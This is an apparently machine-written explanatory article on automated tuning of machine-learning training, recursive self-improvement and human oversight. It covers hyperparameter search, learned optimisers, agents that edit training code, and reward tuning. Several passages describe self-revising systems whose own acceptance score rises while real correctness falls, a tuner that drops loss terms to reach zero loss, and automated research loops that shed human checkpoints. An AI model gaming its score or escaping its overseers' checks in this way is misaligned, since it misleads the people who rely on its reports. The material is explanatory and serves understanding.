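# Automated tuning in machine learning, recursive self-improvement and human oversight

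## How machine-learning systems are tuned

In machine learning, tuning means choosing the settings used to train a model. These include the size of the model, the data it learns from and how fast it changes during training. For a long time researchers chose them by hand, guided by trial runs and experience. Programs now make many of these choices, and some of those programs were themselves built with machine learning, including AI models that write and run experiments. If an AI model tunes the model that will replace it, and the replacement is better at making further improvements, researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The idea and the worry about whether people could stay in control of such a process both date from the 1960s.

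### One training run

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. A small one contains millions of numbers, called weights, that its predictions depend on. The weights start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. The computer gives the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the words that come next, and combines the errors into a single number called the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch.

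The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

A model with a single weight shows why the learning rate matters. Suppose the loss is (w − 3)², so the best weight is 3, and training starts at w = 0. The slope is 2(w − 3), so each step multiplies the distance from 3 by (1 − 2 × learning rate). At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance shrinks by a fifth each step and is about 0.03 after 20 steps. At 0.01, it is still about 2 after 20 steps. At 1.1, each step overshoots 3 and lands farther away than it started, and after 20 steps the weight is more than 100 from 3.

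Hyperparameters are settings fixed from outside the training run, such as the learning rate, the number of layers in the model and the amount of text in each batch. In many runs the learning rate falls during training, but it follows a schedule that somebody chose beforehand.

When the run ends, the person in charge needs to know whether the model has learned something general or only memorised its training text. To find out, they measure the loss on text set aside before training, which is called the validation score. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, drew their validation text at random from the same collection as the training text and kept the two strictly apart. The person then trains again from the beginning with another learning rate and compares the scores.

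The search is often simple. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a test of three learning rates, 0.001, 0.0006 and 0.0003, on models with 1.3 billion weights. The final loss did not depend much on the rate, so the researchers decided to consider smoothness as well, and looked for a fairly high rate at which training ran without sudden jumps in the loss. They chose 0.0006 for most designs and 0.0003 for two that needed the lower rate to train smoothly.

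### The two-level problem

Tuning involves two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop trains a model with fixed settings, changing only its weights. The outer loop changes the settings based on the results. The tuner is whatever runs the outer loop, and may be a person, a search algorithm, a learned network or an AI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a programming environment).

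Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, put this in mathematical form. Write S for the settings, w for the weights, L for the loss on the training data and V for the loss on the validation data. Then:

Inner loop: w(S) = the weights w that minimise L(w, S)

Outer loop: best S = the settings S that minimise V(w(S))

To score one value of S, the tuner has to run the whole inner loop. Here is a case with three learning rates and invented scores:

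| Learning rate | Training loss L | Validation loss V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 2.90 | 3.00 |
| 0.001 | 2.40 | 2.65 |
| 0.003 | 2.25 | 2.80 |

The outer loop picks 0.001 because the model trained at that value does best on text it has not seen. The model trained at 0.003 has the lowest training loss but does less well on new text, a sign of memorising. A careful tuner might next try 0.0007 and 0.0015.

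If the inner loop found the weights with the lowest possible loss, as the formula assumes, and there were only one such set, the learning rate would make no difference because every rate would lead to the same weights. The learning rate matters in practice because training stops before reaching that minimum. Franceschi and colleagues replace the perfect minimum with the weights that training reaches after a fixed number of steps, which allows the learning rate to be included among the settings in S. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the fact that computers rarely solve the inner problem exactly as one of the method's limits. It also warns against using the same validation data repeatedly. With enough settings to choose from, one of them will score well partly by luck, and the outer loop will pick it. Researchers usually guard against this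 by keeping a third set of data that neither loop uses.

The outer loop also takes a lot of computing. The comparison of training methods in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) involved training 2,900 models, which took roughly 30,000 hours of graphics-chip time, to make it fair. Zhou and colleagues call trial and error unacceptable for the largest models, where one run can last weeks or months. They instead tried seven learning rates between 0.00008 and 0.002 on models with 550 million to 3 billion weights. Plotted against the logarithm of the learning rate, the validation loss formed a U, with the best rate for that model at the bottom. From many such curves they fitted a formula that predicts the best rate for bigger models and more data. The formula lowers the best learning rate by about 14 percent when the model doubles in size, and by about 22 percent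 when the training data doubles. They then used it to train a model with 12 billion weights without running the outer loop at that size, relying on the pattern from smaller models to hold.

### Reward and proxy

When a system learns to predict the next word, the text provides the right answer. For other tasks, engineers train a system by trial and error using a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. A system learning to write computer programs might receive a reward of 1 when its program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. Like the learning rate, the reward is a setting that a person or an automated system chooses from outside the training run.

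A tuning score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. People want programs that work, for example, and test results are a proxy for that, but a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that no test covers. Franceschi and colleagues also call the validation loss a proxy, since it stands in for the error on all the data the model will ever be given. That error is itself a proxy for something vaguer, such as usefulness to the people who will work with the model.

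The choice of proxy can change the outcome of tuning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes predicting a large language model's best learning rate from smaller training runs, much as Zhou and colleagues did, and reports that the prediction depended strongly on which dataset was used to measure the loss. A worse problem arises when the proxy improves while the result it stands for gets worse. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that revise themselves, cites evidence that the score such a system uses to accept its own changes can rise while the correctness of its work, measured from outside, falls, a decline that a tuner using only the score would not detect.

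### From one model to its successor

In the tuning described so far, the settings serve a single model and are no longer needed once it is trained. Franceschi and colleagues point out that in meta-learning, the branch of the field concerned with learning how to learn, the settings matter more than the trained models. Researchers train models on many tasks to find settings that will work on new ones, so what a tuner learns from one model can carry over to the next.

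The tuner can also be an AI model. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, published an experiment called autoresearch in which an AI agent replaced the person who reads the score. According to *Large Discovery Models* (2026), the agent edits a single file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes, reads the validation score and tries another change. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, these changes sped up training by 11 percent, according to Karpathy. Kahn also noted that this falls short of self-improvement because the agent was tuning a different and much weaker model than the one it ran on, so the changes did not make the agent itself better at finding improvements.

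The agent could also tune the training of the model that will replace it. Model 1 proposes settings, and the inner loop trains model 2 with them. Model 2 then takes over as tuner and proposes settings for model 3. This process is recursive self-improvement only if the gains include a better ability to make further gains. Model 2 might be a better translator than model 1 but no better at tuning. Pu and colleagues also require that the procedure for revising the settings is itself revised and then guides later rounds, whereas ordinary automated tuning keeps its search rule fixed.

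*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that recursive improvement can run through a whole research operation, including human staff, AI agents, automatic tests and computing hardware, and does not require a single AI to rewrite itself.

### Where the idea comes from

The classic statement of recursive self-improvement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician Irving John Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it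 was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's 1965 argument gives a reason to expect that better machines would follow the first ultraintelligent one, but it does not establish how much better each would be than the last or how long each would take to build. Without those two quantities, nobody can say whether the sequence explodes or levels off. Good also described tuning, though he did not call it that. He expected the machine to contain a large artificial neural network that would learn from experience if its designers chose its parameters correctly, and he thought they would find the right ones by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. In his account, people run the outer loop until the first ultraintelligent machine exists, and machines do all the designing after that.

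Good offered no algorithm. Twenty-two years later, Jürgen Schmidhuber looked for one in his thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. The second problem also requires strategies, which can themselves be improved, so Schmidhuber saw no reason to stop at the first level up. His method was to apply some initial strategies to themselves so that better ones could evolve. Schmidhuber reported that his experiments did not produce a concrete case of a system that improved its own way of learning, and he judged the computers of the day too weak to make one likely.

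An earlier program, EURISKO, modified its own rules of thumb. But Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, that its success depended heavily on its human user, who interpreted the output and weeded out the rules that led nowhere. The user thus supplied the judgement that an outer loop needs.

### Two claims

The first claim is that automating tuning removes human oversight. A person who reads a validation score and picks the next setting is a human checkpoint, a point where the process waits for someone who can understand, refuse or change the next step. Once a program picks the setting, the process no longer waits there. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for AI research as a whole. It reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and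 Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Toner and colleagues expect that as AI systems do more of the research, less of the output will be in a form that people can follow and there will be less time to review it, while competition pushes companies to automate anyway. Karpathy, however, let an agent choose the individual changes but still wrote its instructions, chose the score and set the time limit. Whether automation removes oversight or only shifts it to other decisions depends on which decisions people keep and whether they can still understand what they are deciding.

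The second claim is that the resulting loop could run away without agency, meaning that nothing in it need choose actions for their expected effects on the world. In runaway drift, the systems move away from their intended purpose, and the movement grows from one generation to the next. In runaway growth, each generation's improvement is larger than the last, or comes sooner. Neither requires the kind of AI system that several participants in the 2025 workshop feared, one that would turn automated research towards unwanted goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a forerunner of this claim, Eric Drexler expects AI technology to improve recursively across many separate systems, and contrasts this with self-improvement inside a single opaque agent. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models the research process as a whole. In its model, AI capability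 raises the productivity of research, part of that gain survives development, and after a delay it results in a more capable successor. If the second claim is right, a company could establish that none of its models has goals of its own and still have a runaway loop.

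## Programs that tune training settings

Both claims depend on how much of the outer loop a program can take over. The simplest tuners choose values from a list that a person wrote. Others adjust a setting while the model is training, or use a neural network in place of the formula that updates the weights. AI agents can rewrite the training code. In the doctoral thesis *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) distinguishes such methods by which designs they can reach and how they search among them.

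### Searching a list of settings

A person first decides which settings the program may change, and how far. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tuned 14 settings of the small language model from Karpathy's autoresearch. These included the number of layers, which could range from 4 to 24, and four learning rates for different parts of the model. Even five values per setting would give about 6 billion combinations. At five minutes of training each, trying them all would take some 58,000 years, so a search algorithm has to pick the few hundred trials worth running.

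Random search draws each setting's value at random from its range. Suppose there is time for nine trials to tune the learning rate and batch size. A grid of three learning rates and three batch sizes tests only three learning rates, while nine random trials test nine, which helps if the learning rate matters much more than the batch size. But random search doesn't use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones.

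Bayesian optimisation uses the earlier trials to choose the next one. It fits a cheap statistical model, the surrogate, to the scores so far. For any settings, the surrogate gives a predicted loss and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. The program then looks for the settings with the highest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best loss so far, counting a trial that does not beat it as zero. If the predictions follow a bell curve with spread u, then:

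expected improvement = u × [φ(z) + z × Φ(z)], where z = (best loss so far − predicted loss) / u

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. Suppose the best loss so far is 2.62 and there are two candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted loss | Uncertainty u | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to earlier trials | 2.60 | 0.02 | 0.022 |
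| B, far from any earlier trial | 2.65 | 0.15 | 0.046 |

The program tries B because B has a fair chance of being much better than the current best, even though the surrogate predicts that it will be worse. The program then adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and chooses again.

A popular variant, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), splits past trials into a good group and the rest. It estimates how common each value is in each group and proposes values that are common among the good trials and rare among the others.

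CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws a batch of candidates from a cloud of possible settings:

candidate = m + σ × (a random draw from a bell curve with covariance C)

The cloud's centre is m, its overall size is σ, and the matrix C describes its shape. After scoring the candidates, the algorithm moves m towards the best ones and adjusts C to stretch the cloud in their directions. σ grows when the centre keeps moving the same way and shrinks when successive moves cancel out. The cloud's shape reflects how settings depend on one another. For example, a deep model or a large training batch might fit in a chip's memory separately, but using both might crash the run. The cloud then tilts so that candidates with more layers tend to have smaller training batches.

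These algorithms learn which values work well for one model and one set of data. People still choose the list of settings, their ranges, the score and the number of trials, and the search cannot find a change that is not on the list.

### Tuning while the model trains

The search algorithms above choose all the settings before a run starts and learn from its final score. Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, changes the settings of a group of models as they train. Suppose four models start with learning rates of 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the program compares their validation scores and finds that the model at 0.003 is the best and the one at 0.01 is the worst. It overwrites the worst model's weights and learning rate with those of the best. It then multiplies the copied rate by 0.8 or 1.2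 at random, so the copy continues at 0.0024 or 0.0036. All four models train for another 1,000 steps, and the program compares them again.

By the end, the winning model's weights may have been trained at a dozen different learning rates. The method produces both a trained model and a schedule of settings, perhaps with a learning rate that is high early and low late, using roughly the compute needed to train the four models once. People still choose which settings vary, how many models to train, how often to compare them and how far to perturb the copies. Copying weights prevents the method from tuning some settings, such as the number of layers, because the weights of a 12-layer model do not fit into a 16-layer one. It can also favour settings that improve results quickly.

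Population-based training finds by trial whether a higher learning rate would help, but calculus can sometimes give the answer directly. Ordinary training calculates how the loss changes when a weight changes. A meta-gradient is the same kind of calculation for a setting, such as the learning rate. It shows how the loss after an update changes when a setting used in that update changes.

Take the model with a single weight, whose loss is (w − 3)². At the starting point, w = 0, the slope is −6. One step with learning rate r gives:

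new weight = 0 − r × (−6) = 6r

loss after the step = (6r − 3)²

slope of that loss with respect to r = 12 × (6r − 3)

At r = 0.1, the new weight is 0.6, the loss is 5.76 and the slope is −28.8, which means that a higher learning rate would have lowered the loss. The outer loop then adjusts r in the same way that the inner loop adjusts w. With an outer learning rate of 0.005, r rises by 0.005 × 28.8 = 0.144. If training restarts from w = 0 each time, the first rounds look like this:

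| Round | Learning rate r | Weight after one step | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 0.244 | 1.46 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 2.02 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.395 | 2.37 | 0.40 |

The learning rate approaches 0.5, where a single step lands exactly on 3. In practice, the outer loop would usually measure the loss on validation data and look ahead over many steps. Looking that far ahead takes a lot of memory or extra computing because the program must trace the effect of r through each step. If it looks ahead over too few steps, it can settle on a value that helps early in training but does harm later. The method also doesn't work directly for the number of layers, which cannot change by a tiny amount and so has no slope.

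Somebody also had to choose the outer learning rate of 0.005. Kirsch argues more generally that each automated level in learning to learn has a hand-designed level above it, and that automating that one too would still leave some human engineering at the top. Kirsch answers that the top level can be simple and inefficient as long as the learning method it finds works on many tasks.

### Learned optimisers and update rules

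People also designed the formula for changing a weight, which subtracts the learning rate times the slope. A learned optimiser replaces this formula with a small neural network that takes in the slope for each weight and outputs the change to make. To train this network, the outer loop uses it to train another model for a while, measures how well that model does, and adjusts the network so that the next model will do better.

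Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues showed in 2016 that such a network could beat standard hand-designed formulas on problems similar to those it had practised on. But an optimiser that had learned on small networks with one type of artificial neuron failed on networks with another type. In 2022, Google researchers built a far larger version, VeLO, using about 4,000 chip-months of computing and a wide variety of practice tasks. Users don't need to set a learning rate for VeLO, but it did less well on models much bigger than those it had practised on. In both cases, people still chose the practice tasks and the loss, and the optimiser was given slopes calculated with ordinary calculus. Kirsch notes that giving a learned optimiser the slopes may limit what it can discover, since they are the main signal for learning.

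Reinforcement learning, the usual name for training with a reward, gives the outer loop more to discover. When a program learns to play a video game, nothing tells it which move was right. Its designers have to invent useful things for it to predict, such as the total reward likely to follow a move, and a rule for learning from those predictions. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, looked for such rules automatically. In 2025 a team at DeepMind that included several of the same researchers published a much larger attempt, DiscoRL, in the journal *Nature*. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a process that works as follows:

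1. A game-playing network puts out the probability of each move, along with extra numbers that have no assigned meaning.
2. A second network, the meta-network, takes in the player's moves, rewards and outputs, and produces a target for each output.
3. The player's weights change so that its outputs move towards the targets.
4. After some of these updates, the outer loop estimates how well the player is doing. It then uses a meta-gradient to change the meta-network so that its targets lead to higher rewards.

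The meta-network starts out random, so its targets are useless at first. Many players share it, each in its own game, and the rule improves as they train. After discovery ends, the meta-network stays fixed and can train new players from scratch.

The researchers trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari video games. They tested it on two other collections of games, then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103. They tried both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing rules on several benchmarks, and that it improved when trained on more games and a wider variety of them. Some of the extra numbers had also come to predict events such as large rewards.

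Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 took 2,048 processor cores running for 60 hours. Gaspard also tested the released rule against DQN, a hand-designed rule from 2015, on six tasks. Disco103 had the higher average score on two of them, the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, and DQN had the higher score on the other four. On Breakout, Disco103 scored 1.6 points and DQN scored 9.2. The test put Disco103 at a disadvantage because the players were small, received the contents of the console's memory instead of the picture, and trained for 4 million steps, compared with 20 million to 200 million for players in DiscoRL's discovery. However, people usually choose a general learning rule because they expect it to cope with such changes, and DQN often coped better on these tasks.

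DiscoRL's designers still chose the games, the reward, the form of both networks and the method for training the meta-network. Gaspard tried to automate the choice of games by generating them with random neural networks, and ran a smaller version of the discovery process on 16 of these games. The resulting rule trained players better than an untrained rule did on all 26 games in the study, but it scored below DQN on all six human-designed games.

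### Agents that edit training code

An outer loop can also search for training methods written as ordinary code. Kirsch explains that this has been hard because code has no gradient to follow. The search has to try changes and see which ones help, and most random changes break the program. A language model's edits are more likely to work because it has learned from a great deal of existing code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) suggests that many systems for discovering learning rules could benefit from including a language model.

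Karpathy's autoresearch applies this approach to training language models. According to the blog Garry's List, only three files matter: the training code, the written instructions, and a fixed file that prepares the data and calculates the score. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, and lower is better. Because the score does not depend on how a model splits text into pieces, models that split it differently can be compared fairly.

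The agent can change the number of layers, the optimiser or the training loop itself without being given a list of settings. Ferreira and colleagues report that it brought the score to about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) contrasts such agents with Bayesian optimisation, which updates its surrogate model after every trial. A language model's knowledge is frozen, so it adapts only through the record of past trials in its prompt.

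### Agents against classical search

A score of 0.978 means little without a conventional algorithm's score to compare it with. Ferreira and colleagues ran that comparison in March 2026 with nine methods. Four were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, a form of Bayesian optimisation that uses decision trees as its surrogate. Four relied on a language model. Two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses the language model as the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation. The other two were agents, one that could only choose values for the 14 settings and one that could rewrite the training code, as in autoresearch. The ninth method, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model.

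Every method tuned the same model, with about 50 million weights, in five-minute trials. Each method had 24 hours of training time, excluding the language model's response time, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds (different random starting points). A program extracted the 14 settings from Karpathy's code, but the researchers set the ranges by hand. All methods started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991. Trials that ran out of memory received a score of 100, far worse than any real result. The main comparison used Qwen3.5, an open language model with 27 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers also ran the code-editing agent and Centaur with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 from the AI company Anthropic and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

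| Method | Language model | Average best score | Trials out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5 | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent | Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5 | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Code-editing agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 3% |
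| LLAMBO, original design | Qwen3.5 | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | Qwen3.5 | 0.9882 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings | Qwen3.5 | 0.9904 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that classical methods beat agents working alone, even when the agents use the strongest models of the time. The gap is clear for Qwen3.5, with which two methods did worse than random search, but not for Opus 4.6. The code-editing agent using Opus 4.6 trailed TPE by 0.0002, and each method's results varied by about ten times that much from seed to seed.

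The paper's main explanation is that language models lose track of what they have already tried. Both versions of LLAMBO ran out of memory about as often as random search. TPE and CMA-ES, which keep a running numerical summary of past trials, learned to avoid the settings that crash. The researchers conclude from this that avoiding crashes matters more than trying a wide variety of settings. But the agent limited to 14 settings almost never crashed and still came last. It hardly explored, with consecutive trials about a seventh as far apart as TPE's, and its final score barely improved on Karpathy's starting settings.

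Code editing also requires a capable model. The best score from a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion weights was 0.9910. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper Google model, 87 to 94 percent of the trials failed, mostly because the edited code crashed. The tests may understate what agents can do, because the researchers switched off Qwen3.5's step-by-step reasoning and gave none of the language models tools for looking things up or analysing code.

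Centaur pairs a language model with CMA-ES, an algorithm that keeps track of earlier trials. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial by sampling from a distribution. In 30 percent of trials, the language model also receives the centre, size and shape of that distribution, the five best results and the last 20 trials. It can then replace the proposal, and nearly always does. In one trial, it changed the proposed batch size from 61 to 64, a power of two that suits the hardware better, and switched the model being trained to a type of attention that uses less memory. CMA-ES updates its distribution after each trial, including those where the language model chose the settings.

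Centaur had the best average, and it scored 0.9766 even with the small Qwen3.5 as its language model. The reason the combination works is less clear. In the one run that the paper analyzes in detail, the language model chose 32 percent of the trials but produced only 25 percent of the improvements, so it produced fewer improvements per trial than CMA-ES. Its suggestions may have helped by steering CMA-ES away from poor regions, since Centaur's results varied much less between seeds than those of CMA-ES alone. Giving the language model 80 percent of the trials made Centaur worse than CMA-ES alone.

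### Newer models and other tasks

A May 2026 update to the project page for *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* added more seeds and two more Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. The code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 and the agent limited to 14 settings with Opus 4.7 now had slightly better averages than TPE, but a gap that large would appear about four times in ten if the methods were equally good. Over five seeds, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did not repeat Opus 4.6's advantage. TPE's average had also improved with more seeds, so three runs per method had been too few to separate the leaders.

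Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, found that agents did better on smaller problems. Li gave Opus 4.6 a coding tool that let it edit files and investigate errors. In one task, it tuned eight settings for training a small language model to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agent averaged 92.4 percent accuracy after about nine training runs, against 92.2 percent for TPE after 20. That difference is about two of the 872 test sentences, so the agent tied with TPE in about half as many runs. On another task, predicting people's income from census data, the agent tied with CMA-ES in a third as many trials.

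Most of the agent's gain in the sentence task came from its first proposal. In a third task, on image recognition, two of three runs ended with identical values for all 16 settings. Both results suggest that the agent relied on prior knowledge of good settings and needed little search. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* tested language models on unfamiliar mathematical functions, where they could rely less on such knowledge. The models made greedy improvements to the solutions they already had, and did worse than classical algorithms where the task required real exploration.

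Researchers have responded in opposite ways. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) gives an agent a surrogate it can use for each decision, much as Centaur shares the state of CMA-ES. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) removes the outside algorithm and has a single purpose-built agent run the whole search. It reports that general-purpose coding agents often get stuck on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best available.

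*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that used newer models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Chen and colleagues started from Karpathy's code but changed the goal from finding the best score to finding the most efficient program that still scored below 1.05. There were nine targets, such as the fewest weights or the least training time, with 100 experiments for each. TPE came last in the Opus 5 group. Its smallest model had 26.4 million weights, compared with 13.2 million for the best agent's.

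This does not overturn the earlier result, because TPE could only choose values from its list, while the agents could change the design. One of the agents' ideas was to store a single layer and apply it eight times, with separate adjustments for each pass, which eliminates most of the weights that eight different layers would need. TPE can find this design only if a person has already added it to the list. The search procedure around the agent mattered less than one might expect. With both models, a simple loop that kept one program and changed it step by step came second, ahead of several more elaborate systems.

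### A score, a space and a budget

All of these tuners need a score, a space of allowed changes and a budget. A code-editing agent has a far larger space than TPE, but it still has limits. In autoresearch, the agent cannot edit the file that calculates the score.

The score and its limits determine what the tuner can sacrifice. Chen and colleagues used their simple loop to search for the smallest possible model, with 30 runs for each search. When the model had to score below 1.05, the smallest had 18.9 million weights. When they relaxed the limit to 2.0, the smallest had 0.7 million weights and scored 1.996. The search gave up almost as much quality as the limit allowed because only the number of weights counted as progress.

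The budget for each trial affects which changes look good. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that trials are especially demanding on robots, because each one takes up robot time and wears out the machine. Software tuners usually save time by keeping trials short, but this can mislead them. Chen and colleagues took a program that an agent had found using ten-minute trials and trained it for an hour alongside the original. The agent's program reached a score in 30 minutes that the original took about 48 minutes to match. But its learning rate had fallen to its minimum after about 27 minutes, and the original overtook it at around 51 minutes. At the end of the hour, the original scored 0.930 and the agent's program 0.948 (lower is better).

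## Programs that tune the reward

Autoresearch's scoring file is fixed, so a score of 0.978 means the same thing after 700 experiments as after one. Programs that tune the reward lack this advantage, because changing the reward changes both what the model learns to do and the number normally used to judge whether training went well.

### A yardstick that moves

When a tuner tries a new learning rate and the validation loss falls from 2.65 to 2.60, the model has become better at predicting the same text. Suppose instead that a video service trains two models to recommend videos. Model A learns to predict which videos people will click. Model B learns to predict clicks and also whether people will say they were satisfied, and its loss is the sum of the two errors. The figures are invented:

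| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting clicks | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Error in predicting satisfaction | not counted | 0.30 |
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Viewers who say a week later that the videos were worth their time | 54% | 71% |

Model A has a much lower loss, mainly because its loss leaves out an error that B's includes. A does better on clicks alone, which is all it was trained for. B would do better on a score that combined clicks and satisfaction, but whoever picked that score would already have decided that satisfaction matters. The survey a week later shows that B serves viewers better, and it is a fair test because neither model's loss includes it.

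If an outer loop had no survey, could drop terms from the loss, and kept whichever version gave the lowest loss, it would drop satisfaction, then clicks, and finish with a loss of zero and a model that had learned nothing. A loop that tunes a reward could do the same by giving one point for every action. In the two-level problem, minimising V(w(S)) only works if V stays the same while S changes. When S includes the reward, V has to be a separate measure that someone chooses and the tuner cannot alter.

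Some programs adjust the weights of reward terms that people supplied, for example by counting satisfaction three times as much as a click. Others invent new terms, such as a penalty for titles that don't match the video. In both cases, the survey results still show whether the change helped. A program could also replace the final measure, for example by judging models on hours watched instead of the survey. People would then need another measure to tell whether the replacement was an improvement.

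### Why the best reward can differ from the goal

If people already have a measure of what they want, it may seem simpler to train on it directly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explained why this can be a mistake. They took evolution as their model: animals feel hunger and curiosity, while natural selection counts only reproductive success. They defined a fitness function F, which gives a number to everything that happens in an agent's lifetime, and asked which reward the agent should learn from:

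optimal reward = the reward r that gives the highest average F when an agent learns from r across a range of environments

Finding this r is the optimal reward problem. In one experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They let agents learn under each function for 75,000 steps.

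The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent drank far more often and ate less.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, trace the benefit of tuning the reward to the agent's limits. In their example, a simulated bird searches for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and the designer counts only the worms it eats. If the bird plans three moves ahead and the worm is five moves away, all its options look equally worthless. An extra reward for visiting places it has not seen lately could bring it close enough to find the worm. Their method adjusts the bird's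 reward during its lifetime, using the slope of the worm count with respect to changes in that reward. They also prove that if the choice of rewards is wide enough, a good one can make up for an agent's model of its surroundings, however poor that model is.

The researchers chose the only measure used to judge the agent's reward, a count of worms or meals.

### Tuning how far ahead the reward looks

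A game-playing program usually learns to increase its return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less. The discount factor γ sets how much less:

return = next reward + γ × the reward after that + γ² × the one after that + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a point earned 100 steps later counts for 0.37 of a point, and with γ = 0.995 it counts for 0.61. A low γ often speeds up early learning but can make the program give too little weight to later rewards. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) uses a meta-gradient to adjust γ during training.

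The return cannot serve as the score for this adjustment, because raising γ can increase the return without any change in play. A program that earns one point per step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.995. Xu and his co-authors therefore used two discounts. The program learns from one stretch of play with the γ being tuned. The outer loop then measures the updated program on the next stretch with a fixed reference discount, and moves γ in the direction that improves this result.

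They tested the method on 57 Atari games, with scores scaled so that a human player gets 100 percent. These are the median scores for games that began from positions sampled from human play:

| Discount chosen by hand | Kept fixed | Used as the reference for tuning γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 144.4% | 233.2% |
| 0.995 | 211.9% | 267.9% |

Tuning helped in both cases, but the hand-picked reference still affected the result. The reference had only a small effect under the other starting rule, where tuning reached 280.9 percent with a reference of 0.99 and 275.5 percent with 0.995.

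The changing return also caused problems for the network that the program uses to predict future returns. A prediction of 100 that is correct at γ = 0.99 is half what it should be at 0.995. Xu and colleagues solved this by giving the network the current γ as an input. Without that input, the median score was 183 percent, lower than with no tuning.

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) describes a more flexible version, in which a neural network takes in the reward, the discount and the predicted value of the next state, and learns the objective itself. DiscoRL later took this approach much further. When only the discount γ is tuned, it is judged by the return at the reference discount, which the researchers picked, and that return is calculated from the points that the games' designers decided to award.

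### Rewards written as code

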